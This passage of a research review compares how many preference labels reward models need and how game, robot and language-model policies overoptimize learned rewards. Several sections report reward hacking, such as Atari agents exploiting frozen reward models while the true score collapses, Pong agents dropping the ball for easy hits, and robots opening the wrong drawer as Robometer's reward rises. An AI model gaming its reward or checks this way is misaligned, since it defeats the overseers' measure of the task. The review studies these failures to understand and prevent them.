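The task makes this possible because a run has one of three outcomes, and the last few images usually show which. Every run takes place on one small island with one character, and the test runs come from the same agent as the training runs. The labels are also exact. If a human judge misread the outcome of one run and ranked the whole set accordingly, as many as 14 of the 105 comparisons would be wrong. Jelley and colleagues did not add errors to their labels, so their results do not show how many more runs a less reliable judge would need.

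### Atari with thousands of labels

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) is an older study that used harder games and a different way of counting comparisons. It trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score, which it also blacked out on the screen. In most of its experiments, a program compared pairs of clips and preferred the one that had earned more points, so these preferences were synthetic too. People judged the clips in a smaller set of runs.

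Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The reward model is a small network that scores each moment of play separately, and a clip's score is the sum of these scores. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to clips as it does to whole runs. Scoring single moments gives the agent more frequent guidance than one reward per run, but it makes the reward model's task harder because the model has to identify which moment made the difference.

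The agent learned by Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Before this, it imitated three to nine episodes per game played by an expert game tester. At the agent's speed of 15 steps a second, that is 12 to 84 minutes of play. The agent therefore did not have the broad pretraining of the Bleeding Edge agent, and we can't tell from this experiment how much such pretraining would have reduced the number of comparisons needed.

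The full schedule had 6,800 labels. The program gave 500 of them at the beginning and the rest during training, so the reward model kept learning about situations the agent had only recently begun to reach. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, and even the full schedule covered less than 1% of those steps.

The table compares the two experiments by the amount of play that the labels cover, assuming ten seconds for each Bleeding Edge run.

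| Experiment | Comparisons | Runs or clips | Total length of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding Edge, smallest set | about 100 | about 15 | 2.5 minutes |
| Bleeding Edge, largest set | 499,500 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Atari, shortest schedule | 1,133 | up to 2,266 | 1 hour |
| Atari, full schedule | 6,800 | up to 13,600 | 6.3 hours |

The largest Bleeding Edge set has 73 times as many comparisons as the full Atari schedule but covers less than half as much play. The smallest set is very small by either measure.

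The number of labels that worked best varied a lot between the Atari games. Pong needed very few synthetic labels. In Beamrider, agents without demonstrations scored about 4,000 with 3,400 labels and about 3,000 with twice as many. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each condition had only three runs. In more than half of the games, agents did best with the full label schedule and with demonstrations that were also used to train the reward model.

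Even with 6,800 labels, the learned reward did not always work as well as the game's own score. In Seaquest, the same learning method reached 12,400 when trained directly on the score and 500 when trained on the learned reward. In Hero, the results were 106,000 and 35,000. The learned reward gave the better result in Private Eye and Pong. The agents trained on the true score had an advantage because they received it at every step.

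One reason for the differences is that many comparisons contain almost no information. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are rare, so two random clips usually show none, and the program labels them as equally good. Comparisons also don't record how large a difference is. Ten points against eleven gets the same label as ten against a hundred, and the reward model can learn how much the gaps differ only from other pairs with scores in between.

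### When demonstrations replace labels

Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They counted the time the expert spent playing and assumed that a judge labels 750 pairs an hour. At that rate, the full labeling schedule takes about nine hours.

Demonstrations mattered most in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero. In the first two, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Hero, extra labels did not help unless the agent also had demonstrations. Demonstrations also helped greatly in Q*bert, where the shortest labeling schedule with demonstrations beat the full schedule without them.

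A judge can only compare what the agent does. If the agent never reaches the part of the game where points are available, the reward model can't learn what is good there, however many comparisons it gets. In Bleeding Edge, there was a similar shortage of runs from the right-hand spawn points to the right jumppad, and the remedy was preference fine-tuning on the agent's own highest-scored runs. In Atari, the expert's demonstrations supplied the missing behavior. A fifth of them, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half gave about the same scores as the whole set.

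The researchers also used the demonstrations to generate labels without further human labeling. They paired each clip from the agent's first runs with a random clip from the expert and recorded the expert's as better, which added 1,000 labels to the full schedule. This helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye, ordinary comparisons without these extra labels had made the agent worse than plain imitation. But the method assumes that the expert plays well throughout. The extra labels hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the best tactic, tunneling behind the wall of bricks.

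Enduro, a racing game, was the only game where demonstrations clearly hurt performance. The expert averaged 641 points, while agents trained on 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations reached about 1,600. The training method keeps the expert's moves in its data and continually pushes the agent to value them above other moves, which holds back an agent that could do better. Gradually removing this push improved performance in Enduro but worsened it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

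### Do the agent's features help?

Jelley and colleagues found that a reward model did much better with the agent's features than without them. Ibarz and colleagues had hoped for the same benefit, since their policy and reward model each had to learn to process the game's images from scratch. But training became unstable both when they shared weights between the two networks and when they copied the policy's weights into the reward model. They also tried convolutional (image-processing) layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs. In this experiment, which also included randomly initialized layers, they saw only slight gains on a few games.

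The amount of pretraining could explain much of the disagreement. The Bleeding Edge agent learned from 9,875 hours of the same game, thousands of times more than the Atari expert's longest set of demonstrations. A network probably learns little about Atari screens from photographs of animals and vehicles, so the CIFAR result is almost no evidence about features learned from play.

The baselines also differed. The Atari reward model trained all its layers on the comparisons, including those that process the image. In Bleeding Edge, the random-projection baseline trained only its final network. It also saw one image at a time, while the agent's features covered three seconds, and it supplied half as many numbers per step. Measuring the agent's features against this baseline therefore mixes the effect of pretraining with the effects of a longer view and a better architecture. An untrained copy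 of the agent's network would have separated these effects, as would a reward model that learned to process images from the comparisons alone. The paper reports neither, so its result shows that the agent's features are good enough for judging runs, but not how many labels pretraining saved.

Clip length may matter too. The judgment of a ten-second run depends on where the agent ends up, and an agent that has learned to navigate the island must already represent its position in some form. The judgment of a 1.7-second Atari clip may depend on whether a ball hits a brick. Four consecutive images can show that, so features that summarize a longer stretch of play would help less.

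Jelley and colleagues froze the agent before training the reward model, which may matter more than clip length. In Atari, the two networks trained together, so the policy's features depended on rewards from a model that was still changing. Errors in one network could easily spread to the other, and that instability would hide any benefit from the features. If so, the results are compatible, because Ibarz and colleagues never tested frozen features from a well-trained policy. The amount of pretraining and the freezing seem the most likely reasons for the success in Bleeding Edge, though the weak baseline probably exaggerates its size.

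### Why language models needed thousands

Language reward models also start from pretrained networks, yet they seem to need far more comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did barely better than chance. The average loss was 0.686 at 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 at 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing 50-50. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the answers that the reward model selected, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved them substantially. Larger models needed almost as many comparisons to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other internal results and may be peculiar to their setup.

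The Bleeding Edge reward model differs most from the language reward models in the range of its task. It had to learn one distinction in one place, so its 100 comparisons are more like the number that a language reward model would need for a single prompt. The language reward models had to judge answers to a broad variety of instructions, and each comparison was between two answers to the same instruction, which may have differed only slightly in quality. Neither exact labels nor pretraining alone explains why Bleeding Edge needed so few comparisons, because the language reward models had both. Their labels were exact because they always favored the answer that a larger reward model scored higher.

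More recent work suggests that the threshold is not a general feature of language reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using each answer in only one pair. For each reward model, they let a language model write up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, selected the one with the highest estimated score, and recorded the largest gain in true score that this method achieved. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true score. The best gain followed

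$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For the smallest reward model, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, which leaves little room for a flat stretch below 2,000. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, while growth in proportion to M managed only 57.1%.

Under this curve, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds a little less than the one before. The relationship also held fairly well with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones. This does not show how much noisy labels reduce performance at a given number of comparisons.

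In the theory behind the curve, Aouad and colleagues treat the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution and assume that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset. Tuning can then do no better than pick the best answer that the comparisons cover. The best of 15 draws is on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it, so 67 times as many runs would less than double the possible gain. Comparing every answer with every other, as Jelley and colleagues did with their runs, covers far fewer answers than separate pairs do for the same number of comparisons. But because the gain grows so slowly, under this theory the possible gain is smaller by a factor of at most about 1.4 when the dataset is large.

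Neither assumption fits the jumppads well. Their quality comes in three levels, with small differences in speed within each, and a reward model that recognizes the chosen jumppad in a few runs can recognize it in new ones. After that, more comparisons mostly teach it to rank runs by speed. A designer might instead want an agent to fight more cautiously or be a more enjoyable opponent. These qualities vary by degree and look different in every match, so the language-model figures are probably a better guide to how many comparisons they need than the 100 that were enough for a jumppad.

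## Do the results hold when people rather than game scores supply the judgments?

A rule supplied every label in Bleeding Edge, and the game's own score supplied the labels in most of the Atari runs. These labels contain no slips, fatigue or disagreement between judges, and they favor exactly the quality that the researchers measure at the end. Human judges sometimes press the wrong button or want something other than what the test measures.

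These two problems affect a reward model differently. Suppose one trajectory is clearly better than another and judges pick the wrong one 10% of the time. With enough labels, the fitted Bradley-Terry score difference approaches the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2, which gives the better trajectory a 90% chance of winning. With a 5% error rate, the difference is about 2.9. Random errors therefore shrink the gaps between scores but preserve their order if there are enough labels, whereas more labels do not correct a consistent preference for the wrong thing.

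### Contractors judging Atari clips

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of their Atari runs using labels from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, and they labeled new clips about every six hours while the agent trained. The agents also had the expert's demonstrations and received either 6,800 or 3,400 labels.

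Human labels led to higher scores than synthetic labels in Beamrider and clearly lower scores in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Scores were similar in the other five games: Enduro, Hero, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The similarity in Private Eye and Seaquest means little, because agents did badly there with either kind of label. In Seaquest, they never learned to bring their submarine back to the surface.

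Mislabeling explains only a small part of the gap. The contractors' error rate was between 5% and 10%, and when the researchers deliberately added errors to synthetic labels at similar rates, the errors made little difference in most games. The reward model was also partly protected because its training assumed that one answer in ten was random. It therefore gave every answer a probability of at least 5%, which limits the loss from a single wrong label to 3.0.

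The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where errors at that rate hurt performance considerably, probably because points are so rare. If only five in 100 pairs of clips show a real difference, and a judge wrongly reports a preference in 5% of the other pairs, false preferences will be about as common as true ones.

The larger problem was that the contractors rewarded things the game does not. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize death, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this trapped agents in repetitive behavior that made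 no progress. In Beamrider, however, the contractors' rewards for intermediate steps probably helped.

These comparisons use the game's score as the standard, but a contractor who prefers long rallies in Pong isn't making a mistake. Still, presumably nobody wanted an agent that drops the ball on purpose or hardly moves. The judges saw only 1.7 seconds of play at a time, so they could not see what overall behavior their choices would produce. The mismatch between preferences and score in Pong was also only partial, since scores rose significantly when the contractors gave more labels.

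Short clips did less harm in Q\*bert. The reward model trained on human labels missed small differences, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but it followed the score well over 1,000 steps. The size of the gap between human and synthetic labels remains uncertain because the researchers had only one run with human labels per game when they checked the reward models.

### Marking progress and mistakes in a playhouse

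Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind used people both to train agents and to test them in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The agents act in a simulated 3D house with toys and furniture. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, moves objects or answers. The researchers first trained an agent by behavior cloning on recordings of two people playing these roles. They then let people play the setter with the agent as solver.

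Whole runs are hard to compare in this setting because each has its own room, conversation and tasks. Raters therefore watched one recording at a time and clicked on the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. For example, if the instruction was to put a toilet roll on the bathtub, they marked picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake. Raters gave about 14 marks per five-minute episode, for a total of 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes. Some episodes showed two people, and in others a person had taken over from a failing agent and corrected its mistake.

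The reward model turns the marks into comparisons between two moments of the same episode. It estimates a utility for everything that has happened up to a given moment, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two utilities into the probability that the later moment is better. Training raises this probability when all marks between the two moments are positive and lowers it when all are negative. If there are no marks between them, training pulls the two utilities together, and it ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. Comparisons can again far outnumber judgments. For example, a single positive mark halfway through a 100-step recording gives 2,500 pairs.

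At each step, the agent's reward is the change in utility since the previous step. It therefore gets immediate feedback when it picks up the wrong object, whereas the Bleeding Edge agent got feedback only at the end of a run. A simpler reward model that predicted the marks directly also improved on cloning, but by significantly less.

Abramson and colleagues started the reward model from the cloned agent's weights and trained it before reinforcement learning began. In Atari, where the reward model and the policy trained together, copying the policy's weights into the reward model had made training unstable. That apparently did not happen here, although they report no reward model without the cloned weights for comparison.

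During reinforcement learning, the researchers replayed the human setter's side of recorded episodes and let the agent act freely. This gave the agent plenty of practice, but a replayed setter can't answer a question or react to a mistake. The researchers also continued behavior cloning throughout, which kept the agent close to human play.

In live sessions with people, the tuned agent succeeded in 89% of interactions, which the paper reports as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another. The agent trained by cloning alone did significantly worse and took longer. On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, cloning stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. Even a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters did worse than the tuned one. Tuning improved performance more for moving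 objects than for answering questions.

In the playhouse, agents trained on six kinds of task with exact, rule-based rewards scored well on those tasks but poorly on instructions that people had come up with. This is the reverse of the Atari result, where judgments made by rule usually worked as well as the contractors' or better. The rule in Atari defined success, while the playhouse rules covered only a few of the things people ask for. Synthetic preferences are a good substitute for human ones only if a rule can express most of what people want, as it could for the jumppads.

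The experiment supports tuning with human judgments, but it doesn't show that a few judgments are enough. At five minutes each, the judged episodes add up to about 30,000 hours, roughly three times the entire play data for Bleeding Edge. For tower building alone, the researchers collected 55,000 episodes for a first round of training and another 66,000 for a second, after which the agent scored better than people. They did not test how performance depends on the amount of feedback, so a much smaller set might have worked.

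It is also unclear whether tuning selected skills the agent already had or taught it new ones. In one test, each agent tried 162 difficult instructions ten times each, and people judged the results. Abramson and colleagues report average success rates and completion times. Counting the instructions that the cloned agent completed at least once in ten attempts would have been closer to the test the first prediction requires.

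### Minecraft tasks without a score

In the BASALT competitions, teams build Minecraft agents for four tasks that have no game score: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, penning up two farm animals, and building a house in the style of a village. Judges watch videos of two agents and say which did the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used in chess, turns their verdicts into scores. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the first year even the best agents found caves far less often than people do.

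For the second competition, the organizers provided VPT, a large policy that OpenAI had pretrained on Minecraft videos, along with more than 600 hours of demonstrations of the four tasks. The table shows several entries' average scores, taken from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). The scores are relative, so they rank the entries but don't measure how often any of them succeeded.

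| Entry | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | Human play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Fine-tuned VPT for movement, image detectors, hand-written scripts | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from the most similar moment in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
| voggite | A small cloned policy on VPT's features, with more weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organizers' baseline | VPT with behavior cloning on the demonstrations | −0.32 |
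| KAIROS | VPT with imitation and a reward model trained on human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | VPT, aiming at a reward model trained on human comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The two teams that pursued preference learning did no better than plain cloning, but they didn't clearly do worse, because differences of 0.04 and 0.06 are too small to rank the three entries. Shah and colleagues thought that the previous year's top three teams, whose scores differed by about this much, might finish in a different order if they repeated the evaluation. KAIROS scored slightly above the baseline on caves and houses and below it on waterfalls and animal pens.

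The competition's conditions also made preference learning difficult. The organizers retrained the finalists' agents with at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on one GPU for all four tasks combined. KABasalt spent much of its effort getting reinforcement learning software to work with VPT. These results are therefore stronger evidence that preference learning is hard to set up on a small budget than that human preferences are uninformative.

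Ten hours of feedback may not yield many comparisons in Minecraft. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from the competition, reports that 65 people spent 273 hours on the final evaluation and made 3,049 comparisons. That is more than five minutes per comparison, so ten hours would give about 110. The judges also had to explain their choice in writing and answer several other questions, so choosing alone would be quicker. But the much faster rates that researchers assumed for Atari and Bleeding Edge depend on clips that last seconds, while human demonstrators took six and a half minutes on average to build a Minecraft house.

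Many verdicts contained little information. Judges called the two agents equal in 28% of cave comparisons and 44% of animal-pen comparisons. The organizers also discarded 417 low-quality answers, about 12% of the total, even though they had only admitted workers who had excellent records and passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. The judges' written explanations helped a great deal in finding these answers, and a designer who collects only clicks would not have that check.

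The best agent, GoUp, was still far from human play. Its average score was 1.44 below the weaker human player's and 1.05 above the cloning baseline's. It came closest to people on waterfalls, scoring 1.21 against the weaker player's 1.94. Its lead over the other agents depended heavily on human programming, since it built houses by running fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors.

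Pretraining did make the agents better overall. Milani and colleagues observed that all of the 2022 agents could navigate and differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. UniTeam's agent, which came second, took its actions straight from the demonstrations and used VPT only to judge which moments were alike, so VPT's features were evidently good enough for that. Yet hundreds of hours of demonstrations did not bring the cloning baseline close to human play, whereas the Bleeding Edge agent needed only 50 minutes to reach a jumppad reliably. The baseline may have made poor use of its data, since VPT's size makes it hard to fine-tune.

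### Preferring human play automatically

Preferences can also come from recordings of people, without a judge. The extra Atari labels were made this way, using a rule that preferred the expert's clips to the agent's. NotYourRL, the team that came third in the first BASALT competition, built on the Atari method and used a similar rule because it was short of time. Its rule also preferred the agent's clips to random play and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team's final entry used imitation alone. People and unskilled agents probably differ in so many ways that a network can tell their clips apart without learning to recognize a task's goal, such as a cave.

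ALIGN-GAP, the method that Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) present in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, applies the same contrast to agents that already play well. Reinforcement learning has trained these agents on the game's own reward, and the aim is to give them the style of a particular group, such as cautious beginners or players who race for the finish. A reward model learns to score short stretches of the group's play above the agent's. It then scores what the agent does, τ, against what the original agent would have done in the same situations, τ′:

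$$R_{\text{calibrated}}(\tau) = R(\tau) - R(\tau')$$

The agent therefore gets no extra reward for habits it already had. Training starts with the game's own reward and gradually replaces it with this calibrated one. The gradual change matters because a sudden switch to the raw reward model often made the agent lose skills it had learned.

The researchers used only ten episodes per style. In one test with a simulated running body, the target style earned 125 points on the standard reward, while the original agent earned 103. An agent trained from scratch by behavior cloning on the ten episodes fell 126 points short of the target. Cloning that started from the trained agent fell 31 points short, and ALIGN-GAP fell less than one point short. ALIGN-GAP came closer to the target than the other fine-tuning methods in 17 of 21 tasks. The skill acquired beforehand evidently made the ten episodes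 much more effective, as the second prediction implies.

The "human" players in the running and hopping tasks were other agents, which the researchers had trained on altered rewards, for example with no penalty for effort. The Atari styles came from clusters in Google's Atari Replay Datasets, which appear to be logs of learning agents. People were involved in the running and hopping tests only as a check, and rankings from their evaluations agreed well with those from the altered rewards (correlation 0.87). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the method copes with the variety and inconsistency of real players.

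It also doesn't show what would happen with a behavior-cloned agent. An agent trained for points may play quite unlike people, so the reward model has many differences to learn from. A behavior-cloned base policy already plays like a mixture of people, so it would differ from the chosen players mostly in its copying errors and in whatever sets those players apart from the rest. The reward model might help correct the errors, but it could also treat them as part of the style, and ten episodes may be too few to separate the two.

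## Do game agents overoptimize learned rewards as language models do?

In language models, the damage from overoptimization follows a predictable curve. Atari agents have shown similar damage, but no published study appears to have fitted the curve to a policy cloned from human play.

### The curve in language models

Gao and colleagues could measure overoptimization because the large reward model that labeled the comparisons for the smaller reward models also gave the true score throughout tuning. The policy they tuned had already learned to imitate answers written by people, so it is a reasonable counterpart to a behavior-cloned agent.

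They optimized against the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The network stays the same, but keeping only the best of n answers still moves the behavior away from the starting policy, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Reinforcement learning changes the network itself. With both methods, the gain in true score over the starting policy depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence:

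$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants that differ by method. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score climbs, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors cancel the gain. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so its peak is at d = α/(2β). The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β − β log d, so its peak is at

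$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.5, for both methods.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 1 | 2.72 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 1 nat | 7.4 nats |
| Gain in true score at the peak | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 nats | 54.6 nats |

Picking the best of about six answers moves the behavior a KL divergence of 1 nat from where it started, and picking the best of about 147 moves it 4 nats. Real coefficients differ between the methods, so the table can't show which is better. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it through overoptimization. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

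The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from 7.4 nats to 20, but moves the best-of-n peak only from 1 nat to 1.6. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, and α hardly changed under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different ones on their data, which is normally a reason for caution. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

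Two kinds of error seem to be at work. Random errors in the reward model slow the gain, because some of the answers it picks scored well only by luck. If this noise is well behaved, it can't make the true score fall. A fall then requires the second kind of error, which the reward model makes on answers unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

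At any given KL divergence, the true score was the same with and without a KL penalty; the penalty only made training settle earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Extensions and limits since 2022

Some newer methods tune a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. The formula's error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a curve quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The rise and fall in true score therefore seems general, but it is less certain that the curve includes a logarithm.

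Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons M. In their theory, the gain in true score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain. With p = 1, a hundred comparisons support 5.3 nats and 500,000 support 13.8, so 5,000 times as much data supports less than three times the divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested their theory by selecting or reweighting answers from the starting policy, and testing it on a policy that goes through actual training remains future work.

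A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models to judge short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with a large reference model more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the reference model. With one reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training.

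The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the reference model was itself a quick judge from the same model family, so it may have favored policies trained with quick judges. A small check with a different judge was inconclusive: the quick judges' policies won 42 of 80 comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also found that larger policies peaked earlier with the reasoning judges, after about 130 training steps for the largest policy and 320 for the next largest. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on the KL divergence at the peak. The results may be compatible, since one study located the peak by training steps and the other by KL divergence.

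For agents, the true reward may fall suddenly rather than smoothly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents on deliberately flawed reward functions and made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their networks. In some environments, once agents passed a threshold of capability, the flawed reward rose sharply and the true reward collapsed because the agents had switched to a different kind of behavior. A curve fitted below such a threshold would not predict the collapse. However, a learned reward model may have many small errors instead of one large, deliberate one.

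### Frozen reward models in Atari

To see what happens without new labels, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the beginning.

The results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents found loopholes in the reward model. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game's score plummeted. This is overoptimization as Gao and colleagues later defined it, in agents that learned from pixels. Ibarz and colleagues trace the loopholes partly to timing. Their reward models matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so an agent could sometimes collect reward at moments when it had earned no points.

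Continuing feedback can stop an agent from exploiting errors in its reward model. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it also appears in the clips that the judge compares. The judge doesn't favor those clips, so the next update of the reward model lowers the exploit's reward. Ibarz and colleagues credit this process with preventing lasting damage, because they saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, and then recovered. These drops and recoveries are good evidence for their explanation, since they show exploits appearing and then going away.

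The language-model formula gives a similar answer. If k reward models, each trained on fresh labels, cover a total distance d in equal parts, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final true score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

With the invented coefficients, a policy optimized against one frozen reward model ends up no better than it started once it has moved 54.6 nats. If the same distance were split across four successive reward models, the policy would end up 5.1 points better than it started. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the formula must break down when k is large. The Atari agents had up to 500 rounds, so the formula can explain only the direction of the effect.

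There are other reasons for caution. The program that supplied most of the labels read the game's score, so it would never prefer an exploit that earned no points, though a person watching 1.7-second clips might. The frozen runs also differed from the normal ones in more than the missing feedback, because a new agent may explore the game in a different order and reach situations the judge never encountered with the first agent. Ibarz and colleagues also show the rise and fall for only one run in each of the three games.

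The Atari results can't test the shape of the curve either. By the end of training, the agents took their top-rated action about 99% of the time and otherwise picked at random from 18 actions. Between two such agents, each step adds nothing to the KL divergence if they agree on the top action and about 7.4 nats if they disagree. A small change in estimated values can therefore change the top action and cause a large jump in divergence.

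### Why Bleeding Edge showed no fall

Jelley and colleagues describe no drop in success late in training in Bleeding Edge, and more accurate reward models generally gave better alignment. They think they didn't need the KL penalty because they trained only the last layers, which kept the policy close to its starting point.

That explanation is incomplete. Freezing the rest of the network limits the information that tuning can use, but it doesn't limit the KL divergence. The last layers alone could learn to push the joystick forward whatever is on the screen, which would be a very large change in behavior. A simpler explanation for the useless penalty is that training ended before the peak. If a penalty works like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, it has nothing to offer an agent that is still improving. (In Minecraft, a KL penalty has another use, which is to protect the agent's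 existing skills during tuning.)

The length of training probably mattered. In the language-model experiments without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If game agents behave the same way, a run of 6,000 updates would reach ten times the d of the 600-update run in Bleeding Edge. Exact labels are a weaker explanation, because Gao and colleagues also used exact labels and their policies still overoptimized.

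The goal was also close to what the agent already did. Restricting a policy to runs with a certain outcome produces a KL divergence from the original policy equal to the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability. If the fine-tuned agent took the left jumppad in 30% of its runs, a perfectly efficient tuning method would need a divergence of only 1.2 nats to make it always go left. Real training needs more because it also changes behavior unrelated to the jumppad. Even so, 1.2 nats is small. The limit in the proof by Aouad and colleagues depends on the number of distinct answers in the comparisons, and for the 15 or so runs behind the smallest reward model, it would be 2.8 nats. Their assumptions fit the jumppads poorly, so this is only a rough indication.

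Making an agent reliably do something requires a larger KL divergence from its original policy the more rarely it already does it. If the agent reaches the right jumppad in 0.6% of the runs that begin on the right-hand side, making it always do so from there requires a divergence of at least 5.1 nats. The risk of overoptimization should therefore be greater when a designer asks for something the agent seldom does.

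Success was also hard to fake in this task, because an agent could not earn the reward for a short run without reaching one of the three jumppads. The tuned agent's best runs also looked like runs the reward model had already seen, since the fine-tuned agent had often gone left. A reward model that was accurate at the start would therefore stay accurate, which may be why accuracy was a better guide here than it was for Raychev and colleagues. The lack of ways to cheat and the goal's closeness to existing behavior seem the most likely reasons that no fall appeared, and neither would hold for a vaguer request, such as to fight more cautiously.

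### Success and failure can rise together

Success can also rise while a harmful behavior spreads, and a graph of success alone won't show that behavior. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) studied this in robots, the closest case to game agents outside games. The researchers took a policy trained by supervised learning to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then tuned it with reinforcement learning against Robometer, a published reward model that scores robot behavior from camera images.

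Tuning against the Robometer reward model in simulation raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 17.2%. But the share of runs in which the robot failed at its task and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures did not change significantly, so the increase in those failures came from the reward model. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before tuning to 24.2% after tuning against Robometer in simulation.

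Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of the failures, the robot achieved little. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β (unrelated to the β in the curves above). The probability of each run τ becomes proportional to

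$$\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

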